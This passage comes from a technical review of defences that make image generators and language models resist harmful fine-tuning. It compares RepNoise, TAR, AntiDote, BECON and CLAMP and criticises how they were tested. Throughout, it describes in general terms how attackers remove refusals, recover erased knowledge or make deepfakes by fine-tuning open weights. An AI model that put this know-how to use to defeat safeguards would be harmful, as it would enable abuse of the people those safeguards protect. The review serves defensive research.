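An artist's style has no clear boundary either. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to erase each of ten artists' styles, pictures in the erased style changed by an average of 0.38 on the LPIPS scale, and pictures in other styles changed by 0.21, more than half as much. Protecting Monet may therefore also affect Renoir and other Impressionists, and with them people who legitimately want to learn from Impressionism in general. Protection can also be too narrow. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that a model could still produce *The Starry Night* after Van Gogh's style was removed, apparently because it had memorized that painting. The remedy was to add the painting to the list as a separate item.

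The hardest cases are harmful pictures made of harmless parts. A model that can draw a certain senator and can draw handcuffs can probably draw the senator under arrest. Similarly, an attacker can make sexual deepfakes by fine-tuning a model on ordinary photographs of someone's face, which that person might also use to make a portrait of themselves, and then requesting the sexual content in the prompt. None of the training data is harmful, so the defender has no harmful dataset to imitate. An attacker can also combine two model variants that other people made for innocent reasons. The defender's best option may be to block one of the parts, most obviously nudity, but this also blocks its lawful uses. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), a study of video generators, leaves both "relational concepts" and "policy-dependent safety definitions" to future work.

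### Would broader concepts help?

A developer could try to shorten the list by making each item cover more. This works to some extent for plain objects. Lu and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one per model, and tested three synonyms for each. Recognition fell from 99% to 8% for the erased word and from 84% to 11% for the synonyms, which the method had not been given. EMCID's removal of Van Gogh also held when the researchers misspelled his name.

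Listing harmful concepts in advance works less well for concepts that people can describe in many ways. EMCID changed what the word "nudity" means to the model, but the edited model still produced nude pictures because many other phrases lead to them. Sun and colleagues argue that no fixed set of weights can handle every phrasing of a concept without harming similar concepts. They instead use a second network to generate a new LoRA correction for each prompt. This may suit a company running its own service, but an attacker who has the model files can leave out the second network.

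The condition-number theory shows what can go wrong when a concept becomes too broad. In the earlier example, the benign data varied equally in both directions, and the two harmful concepts had covariances diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4). If the defender treats them as one broad concept with equal numbers of examples, the average covariance is:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{diag}(4,1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{diag}(1,4) = \text{diag}(2.5,\, 2.5)$$

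The broad concept's covariance has the same shape as the benign covariance, so no choice of $\theta$ can make the broad concept harder to learn than the benign task, even though the defender could have made each narrow concept harder. In general, the more a harmful category includes, the more its pictures tend to vary in the same way as all pictures, and the fewer differences a selective defence can exploit.

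Tu and colleagues group related targets, such as nine species of bird, and erase each group with one shared correction while protecting the general concept "bird". This cut the size of the corrections from 28.5 to 7.1 megabytes and slightly improved the pictures of general concepts. But someone still has to name all nine species, and the researchers expect the method to work less well when the targets have little in common.

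### Collecting the examples

The example pictures that IMMA and MIMA need are easy and harmless to generate when the concept is Monet's style, but often impossible to obtain for the worst harms. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, exceptions for research are rare, and generating the images is often illegal too. A developer would have to use a lawful substitute, such as adult nudity, and hope that the protection carries over. Protecting private individuals from deepfakes would require photographs of them, and the people most at risk may be the least willing to give theirs to an AI company. A text dataset can itself be dangerous. Henderson and colleagues include neurotoxins among their examples of uses that developers may want to block, and a good collection of instructions for making them would be valuable to anyone who stole it. They also point out that viewing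 and labelling harmful material can harm the people who do it.

Methods that rely on words instead of pictures, such as ESD, avoid some of this. But *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) argues that text-only erasure is limited by the gap between what a phrase means and what the pictures look like.

### Who chooses the targets?

Henderson and colleagues let the model's developer choose which concepts to treat as harmful, while acknowledging that the choice involves value judgements and can build in biases. Usage policies work the same way. Klyman writes, "Developers alone decide what constitutes acceptable use", and some developers use their policies to keep out competitors or whole industries. They could also immunize a model against fine-tuning for a rival product.

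Governments may also want to influence which concepts are listed. Klyman notes that Chinese guidance from February 2024 names 31 risks that developers must guard against, including "subvert[ing] state power". A method that makes a model hard to train on pornography might also make it hard to train on political cartoons.

These choices are harder to see and to reverse in an immunized model than in a usage policy, which anyone can read and a developer can amend within a day. Nobody can read a list of blocked concepts off the weights, and the developer cannot change copies that have already been downloaded. A hospital whose fine-tuning fails might never learn that a defence against pornography caused the failure. The developer could publish the list, which would help the hospital and let the public object to particular items, but attackers could then see which harmful concepts it leaves out.

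## Do language-model defences carry over from one kind of harm to another?

The developer of a language model also has to choose which harms to prepare for, but one harm can cover far more than one painter's style. If training a model to resist questions about burglary also protected it against questions about poisons, a short list of harms might be enough. There is some evidence that protection carries over to similar harms, but tests between very different ones, such as biological weapons and hacking, are much harder to find.

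### Categories of requests and domains of knowledge

In a language model, the counterpart of a concept is either a category of harmful requests or a domain of dangerous knowledge. BeaverTails, a dataset used in much of this research, has more than 300,000 question-answer pairs, which people sorted into 14 categories such as animal abuse and violent crime. WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Its questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous material, not the material itself.

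Preserving a model's refusals and making its harmful knowledge inaccessible require different defences. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain the information, and a defence for refusals only tries to stop fine-tuning from bringing it out. An attacker who knows nothing about poisons may be able to bring it out by fine-tuning the model on examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. A defence for knowledge tries to make the information itself inaccessible, so that an attacker would have to find it elsewhere and teach it to the model again.

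Researchers usually test refusals by asking harmful questions after the attack and having a classifier score the answers. A high harmfulness score doesn't mean the answers are useful. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) trained a network with random weights on 10,000 harmful questions and answers. Its answers got an average harmfulness score of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for an actual chatbot after the same attack, although the network had only learned to imitate the text in the dataset. Tests of knowledge measure accuracy on WMDP, where guessing gets 25% of the answers right.

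An attacker's data can differ from the defender's by a little or a lot. It might contain new questions from the same dataset, questions that someone else collected, a category that the defender left out, or a different domain. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, which made generalization one of its four conditions, proposes testing the left-out category by immunizing the model on BeaverTails without, for example, animal abuse, and then attacking it with the animal-abuse examples. The paper calls it an open question how much transfer anyone can realistically expect.

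### Making harmful text look like noise

Representation Noising, or RepNoise, tries to remove harmful information from the model's inner layers. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, ordinary fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place underneath, which would explain why attackers can bring them back so quickly. RepNoise therefore minimizes a loss with three parts:

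$$L = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

- $\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's other abilities.
- $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the inner layers' outputs for harmful text are from random noise.
- $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is the loss on harmful answers. The minus sign means that training raises it.
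- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the last two parts.

The noise term in GIFT, the defence for image generators, works similarly. Both methods need examples of the harm, because the examples determine which outputs to turn into noise.

Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-chat, a small chatbot from Meta. An attack with 10,000 BeaverTails examples at the highest learning rate they tried raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 0.05 to 0.73, but the score with RepNoise was only 0.12. When they left out the noise term, the score reached 0.77, so raising the loss on harmful answers was not enough on its own. In a second test, the attacker trained on 351 examples of toxic text, and the toxicity score after the strongest attack was 0.07 with RepNoise and 0.71 without it. They report that the defence caused no loss of general ability and that the model could still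 learn harmless tasks.

According to the survey, the defence also depends on changing the network's lower layers. Freezing those layers during immunization removed nearly all the protection, while freezing the upper layers made almost no difference.

Rosati and colleagues also wanted to test RepNoise on malicious code, a third kind of harm, but the models wrote it on request even before any attack, so RepNoise had no safe behaviour to protect. A developer who hopes a defence will carry over to another harm therefore has to check first that the model already resists that harm.

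### Training against simulated attackers

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), the defence comes from practice against attacks. The method, called TAR, has two stages. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as training the model to refuse or removing a field of knowledge. Then TAR repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks on the safeguarded model and adjusts the starting weights so that the safeguard survives:

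$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}})$$

- $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, which TAR draws at random from a set of attacks.
- $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the safeguard still works after the attack, and $D_{\text{TR}}$ is the harmful data used to check this.
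- $L_{\text{retain}}$ keeps the model's predictions and inner representations on harmless data, $D_{\text{retain}}$, close to what they were.
- The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between resistance and general ability.

This is the same two-level structure as in MLAC and IMMA. TAR saves computation by treating the attack's change to the weights as fixed, whereas MIMA traces how that change depends on the starting weights.

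TAR's $L_{\text{TR}}$ for dangerous knowledge also differs from MLAC's, which raises the attacker's own loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried MLAC's approach, the loss shot up for the first few simulated steps, but the attacker soon brought it down again. When they trained with an entropy loss instead, the simulated attacker made little progress at any point in its run. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's predictions are. If only four next words are possible, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.1% has a high loss, 6.9, but may still distinguish it from the others. If the model gives each word a probability of 25%, the loss is only 1.4, yet the prediction contains no information about which word is right.

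Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 kinds of attack, which varied the learning rate, optimizer, batch size and data. They report that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and was far more robust than 12 other safeguards at similar levels of general ability. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, who later developed a competing method, cite TAR as an example of defences that greatly reduce a model's general ability as they make it more robust.

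TAR covers refusals and all three WMDP domains, but its set-up suggests that a separate model was trained for each domain. The data to forget come from one WMDP subject at a time, and the weight of the resistance loss is 4.0 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and 3.0 for chemical security. The main comparison averages results across the three domains, so readers could easily take it to describe one model that resists all three.

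TAR's measure of general ability even penalizes transfer. For each domain, Tamirisa and colleagues test the model's remaining ability on all the other subjects in MMLU, a broad exam that includes chemistry and computer security. A biosecurity defence that also made the model worse at chemistry would score lower. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to preserve legitimate science, but anyone designing a defence to do well on this measure would not want it to spread far beyond its target domain.

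### A second network as the attacker

Simulating fine-tuning on a large language model is slow, so *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) instead uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce attacks directly. The hypernetwork takes in the language model's inner activations on a harmful question and generates a LoRA correction meant to make the model answer it. *AntiDote* then trains the language model to give a safe answer even with the correction in place. Training alternates between the two networks, so the attacks change as the defence improves.

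Both sides use the same measure of success. For each harmful question, the defender has a safe answer and a harmful one, and the loss depends on which of them the model finds more likely:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\pi(y_{\text{safe}}) - \pi(y_{\text{harm}})\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the log-probability of an answer, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If the safe answer leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. An attack that puts the harmful answer ahead by 2 raises the loss to 2.13. The hypernetwork is trained to raise this loss and the defender to lower it. The loss depends only on the model's answers, so AntiDote protects refusals and does not aim to remove knowledge. The researchers also train the model on general tasks, in separate steps without the malicious correction, to preserve its abilities.

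The AntiDote tests used 52 attacks and ten models with between 0.6 billion and 27 billion weights. AntiDote reduced the harmful score by up to 78% compared with ordinary safety fine-tuning, was up to 27.4% more robust than competing defences, and lowered performance on general benchmarks by less than 0.5%. The attacks also included clever prompts and direct interference with the model's activations, so the overall results don't measure resistance to fine-tuning alone.

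The training data came from BeaverTails and a smaller dataset, do-not-answer, and covered 16 categories of harm. For testing, Sanyal and colleagues collected 1,300 harmful instructions from BeaverTails and four other sources, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The instructions from the other four were new to the model in wording and origin. But Sanyal and colleagues didn't hold out any category for testing, and the training categories were broad enough that they probably covered most of the test instructions.

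### Making each step less useful

Other methods aim to limit how much an attacker gains from each training step. *Booster* (2024) describes one that simulates a small step of harmful training and penalizes the resulting drop in harmful loss. BECON, the plateau method by Nguyen and colleagues, includes a very similar penalty.

Nguyen and colleagues used BeaverTails for both defence and attack, but kept the examples separate. They point out that the examples for immunization, attack and testing overlapped in a version of the dataset shared by several earlier studies. Some defences may therefore have looked better at resisting new examples than they were. In the new version, the defender had 4,972 examples, the attacker had 4,986 different ones, and the test used 699 other questions.

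An attacker then received the weights of Llama-2-7B and fine-tuned the model with LoRA on harmful examples only. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after different numbers of passes over the attacker's data. Vaccine is an older defence that trains the model to withstand disturbances in its inner representations.

| Defence | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
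|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| Vaccine | 1.6% | 8.3% | 30.0% | 55.1% | 59.4% |
| Booster | 1.4% | 2.6% | 24.3% | 48.8% | 51.9% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

After 100 passes, every model gave harmful answers more than half the time. The attacks used new examples, but all of them came from the 14 categories of harm that the defender had prepared for. BECON and Booster delayed the attack considerably, but a larger learning rate shortened the delay. When the attacker used a learning rate five times as large, BECON's harmful score rose from 1% to 34%.

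Most of these figures come from a single run. Nguyen and colleagues ran the 20-pass attack on RepNoise three times, and the scores were 15.7%, 44.4% and 36.9%. BECON's scores stayed between 24.6% and 27.5%. TAR's poor result also calls for some caution, because a rival team chose TAR's settings for a task that differs from the weapons knowledge in its best-known tests.

BECON somewhat reduced the model's general ability. The model's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%, and its score on a test of common sense fell from 59.0% to 55.3%, but its MMLU score hardly changed. The immunized model learned to sort news articles better than the original did, but was slightly worse at learning to solve school mathematics problems (16.0% instead of 18.2%).

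An attacker with 100 harmful examples made less progress. Fine-tuning all the weights for five passes raised BECON's harmful score to only 5.9%. Nguyen and colleagues don't give the score of an undefended model under the same attack, so it is unclear how much BECON contributed to the low score.

Sarker and colleagues report that CLAMP, which shrinks the attacker's steps, also works on language models. According to Papernotes' summary of their paper, attacks on Mistral 7B failed 31.8% of the time with CLAMP and 29.5% with Booster. On a smaller Llama model, the figures were 26.4% and 25.4%, and the score on the ARC questions fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. These second-hand figures suggest that CLAMP's advantage over Booster is small, unlike its large lead over IMMA on images.

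Li and colleagues tested CLAMP on three language models with roughly 1.5 to 2 billion weights. They split a single dataset, SG-Bench, into 596 examples for the defender, 238 for the attacker and 358 for testing. After ordinary fine-tuning on the attacker's examples, 0.6% to 4.8% of answers were harmful, depending on the model and which of two classifiers judged them.

CLAMP achieved those rates against a weak attack. For one of the models, the harmful rate was 1.2% and the SGR was 79.6%, which implies that the same attack got harmful answers from the original model only about 6% of the time. The other classifier's figures imply about 10%. The reduction was therefore proportionally large, but from a low starting rate. Li and colleagues also found that CLAMP's protection on language models depends on how closely the real attack matches the one the defender simulated.

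### From refusals to biology

Nguyen and colleagues applied BECON to dangerous knowledge as well. They first used an existing method to remove biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, another open-weight model, with or without BECON's additional terms. Then they fine-tuned both versions on the removed material:

| | Before relearning | After 3 passes | With 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal alone | 26% | 51% | 63% |
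| Removal with BECON | 26% | 26% | 36% |

The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions. BECON kept accuracy close to chance in the first attack and prevented most of its recovery in the second. This is good evidence that the same technique can protect both refusals and knowledge removal, if the developer trains a separate model for each.

The test is not evidence that protection carries over, because the attacker's examples came from the same collection that the defender had used for removal. The defence didn't even have to work on new examples about biology, and an attacker with a different microbiology textbook could be harder to stop. TAR isn't evidence of transfer between domains either, because it worked on several only after the researchers had prepared the model for each one.

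### Where transfer has worked

The best evidence that a defence can transfer to a kind of harm left out of its training comes from RepNoise. Rosati and colleagues report that it protected against omitted subsets of harm, "as long as they are drawn from the same distribution" as the attack data. Training on some kinds of harmful question could therefore give a model some protection against others in the same collection. But questions in one dataset share a format, a source and a style of answer. A defence might depend on these features and give no protection against fine-tuning on a forum archive or a chemistry manual.

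BECON has passed a test with data from a different source. In this experiment, a customer uploads 1,000 examples to a company that fine-tunes the model for them, and 100 of the examples are harmful. The other 900 are ordinary mathematics problems. Nguyen and colleagues ran it once with harmful examples from BeaverTails, as in the defence, and once with examples from PureBad-100, a separate collection:

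| Source of the harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | BECON | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 15.6% | 2.2% | 86% |
| PureBad-100 | 11.3% | 2.5% | 78% |

The protection was only slightly weaker with the unfamiliar data, and it also held when the harmless examples were film reviews or news articles. But the company chose the training settings and most of the data were harmless, so this attack was much easier to resist than one on open weights. The experiment used examples from a different source but did not show that they contained a new kind of harm, and BECON had already trained on 14 categories.

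Before the attack, fewer than 1% of the undefended model's answers to the BeaverTails test questions were harmful. Training on PureBad-100 raised this to 11.3%, although none of the attacker's examples came from BeaverTails. An attacker who wants to remove refusals may therefore not need examples of the particular harm they have in mind, since examples of an assistant complying with other harmful requests can help.

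Refusing one harmful request probably uses much of the same machinery as refusing another, so some transfer between harms is likely. But this overlap also lets an attacker choose whichever examples the defence handles worst. If a model resisted training on questions about violence but not on questions about fraud, training it on fraud might make it answer questions about violence as well. A gap in a refusal defence might therefore help attackers seeking any kind of harmful answer, whereas a concept the defence missed in an image generator helps only people who want that concept.

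Defenders can mix many categories of harmful questions in one dataset, perhaps because all the categories involve the same behaviour, complying with a harmful request. BECON and Booster pool 14 categories and still resist short attacks. By contrast, when Zheng and Yeh pooled several artists' pictures in their Joint baseline, the protection almost vanished, possibly because separate artists' styles have less in common.

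Defences that remove dangerous knowledge seem less likely to carry over. The facts needed to grow a virus have little in common with those needed to break into a computer, so removing one set needn't affect the other. Biology and chemistry probably overlap somewhat, but methods such as TAR try to preserve everything outside the chosen domain. A developer worried about all three WMDP domains should probably assume that the defence needs examples from each.

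### Less dependence on the kind of harm

Some methods try to make protection depend less on particular harmful content. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that removing harmful knowledge is not enough, because a capable model can use its general ability to relearn the harmful task. Their defence targets that ability. If fine-tuning keeps pushing the model away from its safety training, the model loses its general command of language and becomes useless to the attacker.

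A collapse of this kind would protect against any misuse that requires coherent text. But the attack has to trigger it, and fine-tuning on an unfamiliar harm might change the weights in a direction the defender didn't prepare for. The collapse could also cause trouble for harmless users if their own fine-tuning triggered it.

In *SGT*, Shin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tie the model's inner representations to a "safety region" that stays stable during malicious fine-tuning. They report that attackers then need much more data to undo the model's safety. Holding a model close to safe behaviour might generalize better than pushing it away from listed harms, but needing more data is only a modest obstacle when attackers can download datasets such as BeaverTails.

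### What a convincing test would need

The table compares what each defence learned from with what it later faced:

| Defence | Harmful data in training | What was new in the test | A new kind of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Harmful questions or toxic text | Subsets of harm left out of training | Yes, within the same distribution |
| TAR | One domain at a time | Attack settings and some datasets | No transfer between domains shown |
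| AntiDote | 16 categories of request | Questions from four other sources | No category held out |
| BECON, refusals | 14 categories of request | Attack examples from another source | Not established |
| BECON, biology | WMDP biosecurity material | Nothing in the attacker's data | No |
| CLAMP | Part of SG-Bench | Other examples from SG-Bench | No |

Nguyen and colleagues warn that BECON may protect less well against harms unlike those in its training data. Their tests can't show how much less, because the training data covered so many categories.

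A single harmful score can also hide a category that has little protection, just as an average over several painters can. BECON's 3.4% after ten passes amounts to 24 harmful answers out of 699. If the questions are spread evenly over the 14 categories, each has about 50, so all 24 harmful answers could in principle fall in one category. The model would then give harmful answers to about half the questions in that category and to none in the other 13. Scores for each category would show whether this happened, without any new experiments.

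Leaving a category out is difficult because an answer in BeaverTails can belong to several. A description of a violent robbery, for example, might count as both violence and theft. To test transfer to violence, a researcher would have to remove every example with that label from the defence's training data, including those that also have other labels, and then attack with violent examples alone. Running the same attack on an undefended model would show how much of the resistance came from the defence. To test transfer between kinds of knowledge, a researcher could protect a model against biosecurity material only, fine-tune it on chemical or hacking material, and see whether it learns more slowly than the original model.

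## How much do the published tests show?

Most published immunization scores come from the researchers who designed the defence, and each score summarizes many training runs in one number. Some of these scores would look good even if the defence had a serious gap.

### Averages over concepts and attacks

A mean similarity gap ratio can suggest moderate protection across all concepts even when one has none. For example, ratios of 40%, 30% and 0% average 23%.

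Zheng and Yeh report MIMA's results mostly as means over each group of concepts. For Kelly McKernan and Van Gogh, the mean by LPIPS was 12.3%, so each could have about 12%, or one could have 25% and the other almost nothing. Zheng and Yeh plot the painters separately for one trio (Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso), and the model resists all three styles. But that plot uses CLIP scores, and by CLIP this trio had the best result of MIMA's ten groups, 14.8% compared with an average of 8.5% for the other nine, so a poorly protected concept is more likely to be in one of the weaker groups.

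The object results have the same problem on a smaller scale. MIMA's 1.4% accuracy on relearned objects is the average of three groups, which scored 0%, 0.2% and 4.1%. Each group had three objects, so 4.1% could mean that the classifier recognized one object in 12% of its pictures and never recognized the other two.

For new subjects such as a castle or a car, Zheng and Yeh also average over four ways of fine-tuning, so a single score for a trio combines twelve results. An attacker needs only the method that works best. Suppose Textual Inversion reaches a similarity of 0.60 on the original model and 0.40 on the immunized one, while DreamBooth reaches 0.80 and 0.76. The SGRs are 33% and 5%, which average 19%. But an attacker would use DreamBooth on both models and lose only 5%. Henderson and colleagues' measures avoid this problem because they compare the attacker's best run on each model.

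### Attacks that would have failed anyway

SGR compares two attacks but doesn't measure whether either one worked. Zheng and Yeh attribute IMMA's negative scores for the chair and the lighthouse to attacks that failed even without immunization. If they are right, two failed attacks can also produce a misleading positive score.

IMMA's object results include a likely example. Putting the classifier's accuracy into the SGR formula gives:

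| Object | Relearned without IMMA | Relearned with IMMA | SGR | Accuracy prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 2.0% | 0.2% | 90% | 1.8 points |
| Church | 73.4% | 11.8% | 84% | 61.6 points |
| Garbage truck | 40.8% | 7.6% | 81% | 33.2 points |

The cassette player has the highest SGR of the three, although there was almost nothing to prevent.

An attack can also fail because the researchers did not try hard enough. Zheng and Yeh used the same settings for each fine-tuning method on every set of pictures. An attacker who got a bad picture of a chair would probably change the settings and try again.

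One remedy is to measure what share of the attacker's gain the defence prevents. Let $S$ be the similarity to the target before any fine-tuning, $A$ the similarity after an attack on the original model, and $I$ the similarity after the same attack on the immunized model:

$$\text{share prevented} = \frac{A - I}{A - S}$$

If $S$ is 0.50, $A$ is 0.80 and $I$ is 0.65, the SGR is only 19%, even though the defence has prevented half of the gain from $S$ to $A$. If $A$ is barely higher than $S$, the attack failed on the original model, and the researchers should strengthen it or leave that concept out.

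### When the test stops

Zheng and Yeh report MIMA's scores for styles after 400 steps of fine-tuning and for new subjects after only 40. They also plot the scores over the course of the attack, and the gap between the two models persists to the end of the plots. But Sarker and colleagues point out that people often fine-tune for thousands of steps, so these tests may cover only the beginning of a real attack.

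The stopping point can even change which of two defences looks better. In Nguyen and colleagues' open-weight test, BECON was well ahead of RepNoise after ten passes over the attacker's data but behind it after 20. Nguyen and colleagues, who designed BECON, published results for the whole range and concluded that their method slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it".

Measuring the condition number doesn't require choosing when to stop fine-tuning, but it describes only the model at release. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* tries to address this weakness.

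### One run, one random seed

Immunization and fine-tuning both use random noise and show the model pictures in a random order. Zheng and Yeh ran each MIMA experiment once, with a fixed random seed (the number that determines the noise and the order). When Li and colleagues repeated MIMA's standard test on four groups of artists, the standard deviations were between 3 and 8 percentage points, so a single score for one group could easily be several points too high or too low.

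MIMA's lead over the two simpler baselines is more certain than any single score. MIMA came first in nearly every comparison, which is unlikely to be luck, even though the groups share some artists and subjects.

Choosing the defence's settings can introduce another error. Zheng and Yeh chose MIMA's learning rate and number of training steps from a list of options by balancing MSGR against MRSGR, the same two measures they report. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The highest score will then be almost four points too high on average. Choosing the settings on one set of concepts and reporting results on another would avoid this error.

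### Pictures from the same model

In the tests on styles and objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the defender's pictures, the attacker's pictures and the "reference" pictures of each style in IMMA's user study. The style tests therefore measure how well a fine-tuned model recovers Stable Diffusion's own imitation of a painter. That imitation is probably good for Monet but may be much less accurate for a lesser-known living artist.

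Using generated pictures could make the results look better or worse. The defender's and attacker's pictures come from the same model and prompt, so they resemble each other more closely than they would in practice, which makes protection easier. But an erased model may relearn its own earlier output more easily than it would learn from photographs of real paintings.

The tests on new subjects use real photographs, but Zheng and Yeh don't describe a separate set for MIMA's attacker, so the defence may have been tested on the same pictures it was trained on. All the test prompts also ask only for "a photo of" the subject. The tests therefore don't show whether the model can put the subject in a new scene, which is what someone making a deepfake usually wants.

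### Old and small models

IMMA and MIMA were designed around Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and much of the work on classifiers uses ResNet-18, a small network from 2015. Li and colleagues also used both models, so their results do not show whether these methods work on newer models.

A defence can work much better on one model than on another. Nguyen and colleagues ran their test of company-run fine-tuning on three language models, with film reviews as the harmless data. Compared with ordinary safety training, BECON reduced harmful answers by 60% on Gemma-2-9B, 69% on Llama-2-7B and 90% on Qwen2-7B.

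Larger models may be no harder to attack. In preliminary tests by Hossain and colleagues, undefended language models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as easy to make harmful as related models with 8 billion.

### Attackers the defender expected

In November 2026, Li and colleagues reported that four methods, including MIMA, gave less protection, and in some cases none, when the attacker differed from the one the defender had simulated. One of the researchers, Chris Thomas, had also helped develop CLAMP, another of the four methods. The findings suggest that the original scores show how much protection a developer gets when the simulation is accurate.

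Hossain and colleagues found much the same with defences for language models. They tested 21 models, five of which other researchers had already defended. Each became harmful under at least one attack while keeping at least 90% of its general ability. On the scale from 0 to 1, every model's worst score was above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before an attack, the TAR model got only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.

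Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues that compared developers' claims with outside tests. Papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside teams found that the best defences withstood only several hundred.

Outside tests can also understate how well a defence works, if the testers use settings that do not suit the model. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting Booster's settings helped against a deliberately weak attack. The harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. The adjustments made little difference against full-strength attacks.

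Defenders can respond by preparing for more kinds of attackers. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a method for image generators that aims to protect against different datasets, fine-tuning methods and settings. A fair test would have to use attacks outside that range, or it would repeat the problem on a larger scale.

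### What a sound test would include

Taken together, these weaknesses suggest six requirements:

1. The researchers attack each protected concept separately, and also attack concepts that the defender never used.
2. They report the worst-protected concept beside the mean, along with the scores before and after fine-tuning.
3. They measure how much training the attacker needs to get a useful result, over a wide range of budgets.
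4. They repeat both the immunization and the attack with several random seeds.
5. They fine-tune the immunized model on many harmless tasks, some of them close to the harmful one.
6. People who did not design the defence attack it, knowing how it works.

On the third point, suppose the original model can imitate a painter convincingly after 200 steps and the immunized one after 600. The defence has tripled the number of steps the attack needs, whether the SGR is high at step 400 or close to zero at step 1,000. Researchers could establish what counts as convincing by asking human judges whether each picture would pass as the painter's work, a question not included in IMMA's user study.

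Repeated runs matter even more for the worst score than for the mean, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low. If ten concepts all have a true SGR of 20% and a single run has a standard deviation of six points, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 11% on average, so a sound defence could appear weak on one concept. Averaging five runs per concept would raise the lowest score to about 16%.

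Harmless fine-tuning needs to be scored separately, because MRSGR does not measure how much immunization damages it. MIMA's MRSGR averaged 4.7% by CLIP and 16.0% by DINO. Every value was positive, so immunization affected the targets more than other subjects, but it could still have noticeably changed the results of harmless fine-tuning. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* adds that the harmless tasks should be ones the model does badly before fine-tuning. Otherwise a model that can no longer learn might still pass.

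The same paper recommends that designers publish the conditions under which their defence fails, and test attacks that range from too weak to teach the model anything to strong enough to ruin the model.

No published study meets all six requirements. The table compares three methods:

| Requirement | MIMA | Condition-number method | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts the defender never used | No | No | New examples and a new source, but no category left out |
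| Worst result beside the mean | Separate results for one trio | One harmful task per model | One overall score |
| Protection against attacker cost | Plots, with scores at one step | Predicted from the condition number | Yes, from 5 to 100 passes |
| Several seeds | No | Three runs on the deep networks | Three in the company scenario, mostly one with open weights |
| Many harmless tasks | Other subjects, scored as a ratio | One, which the network already knew | Three |
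| Independent attackers | Yes, Li and colleagues | Yes, Li and colleagues | Not in either outside evaluation |

IMMA meets the second requirement better than MIMA does, because Zheng and Yeh gave separate results for every artist and object. CLAMP's long attacks partly meet the third. The condition-number method has a gap in its definition as well as its tests, since Zheng and colleagues require only that one other task become no harder.

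For image generators, computing time does not justify skipping the repeated runs. Immunizing ten groups of three styles with MIMA, using five seeds per group, would take about 11 hours on one data-centre processor. The attacks would add to that, but they are also short.
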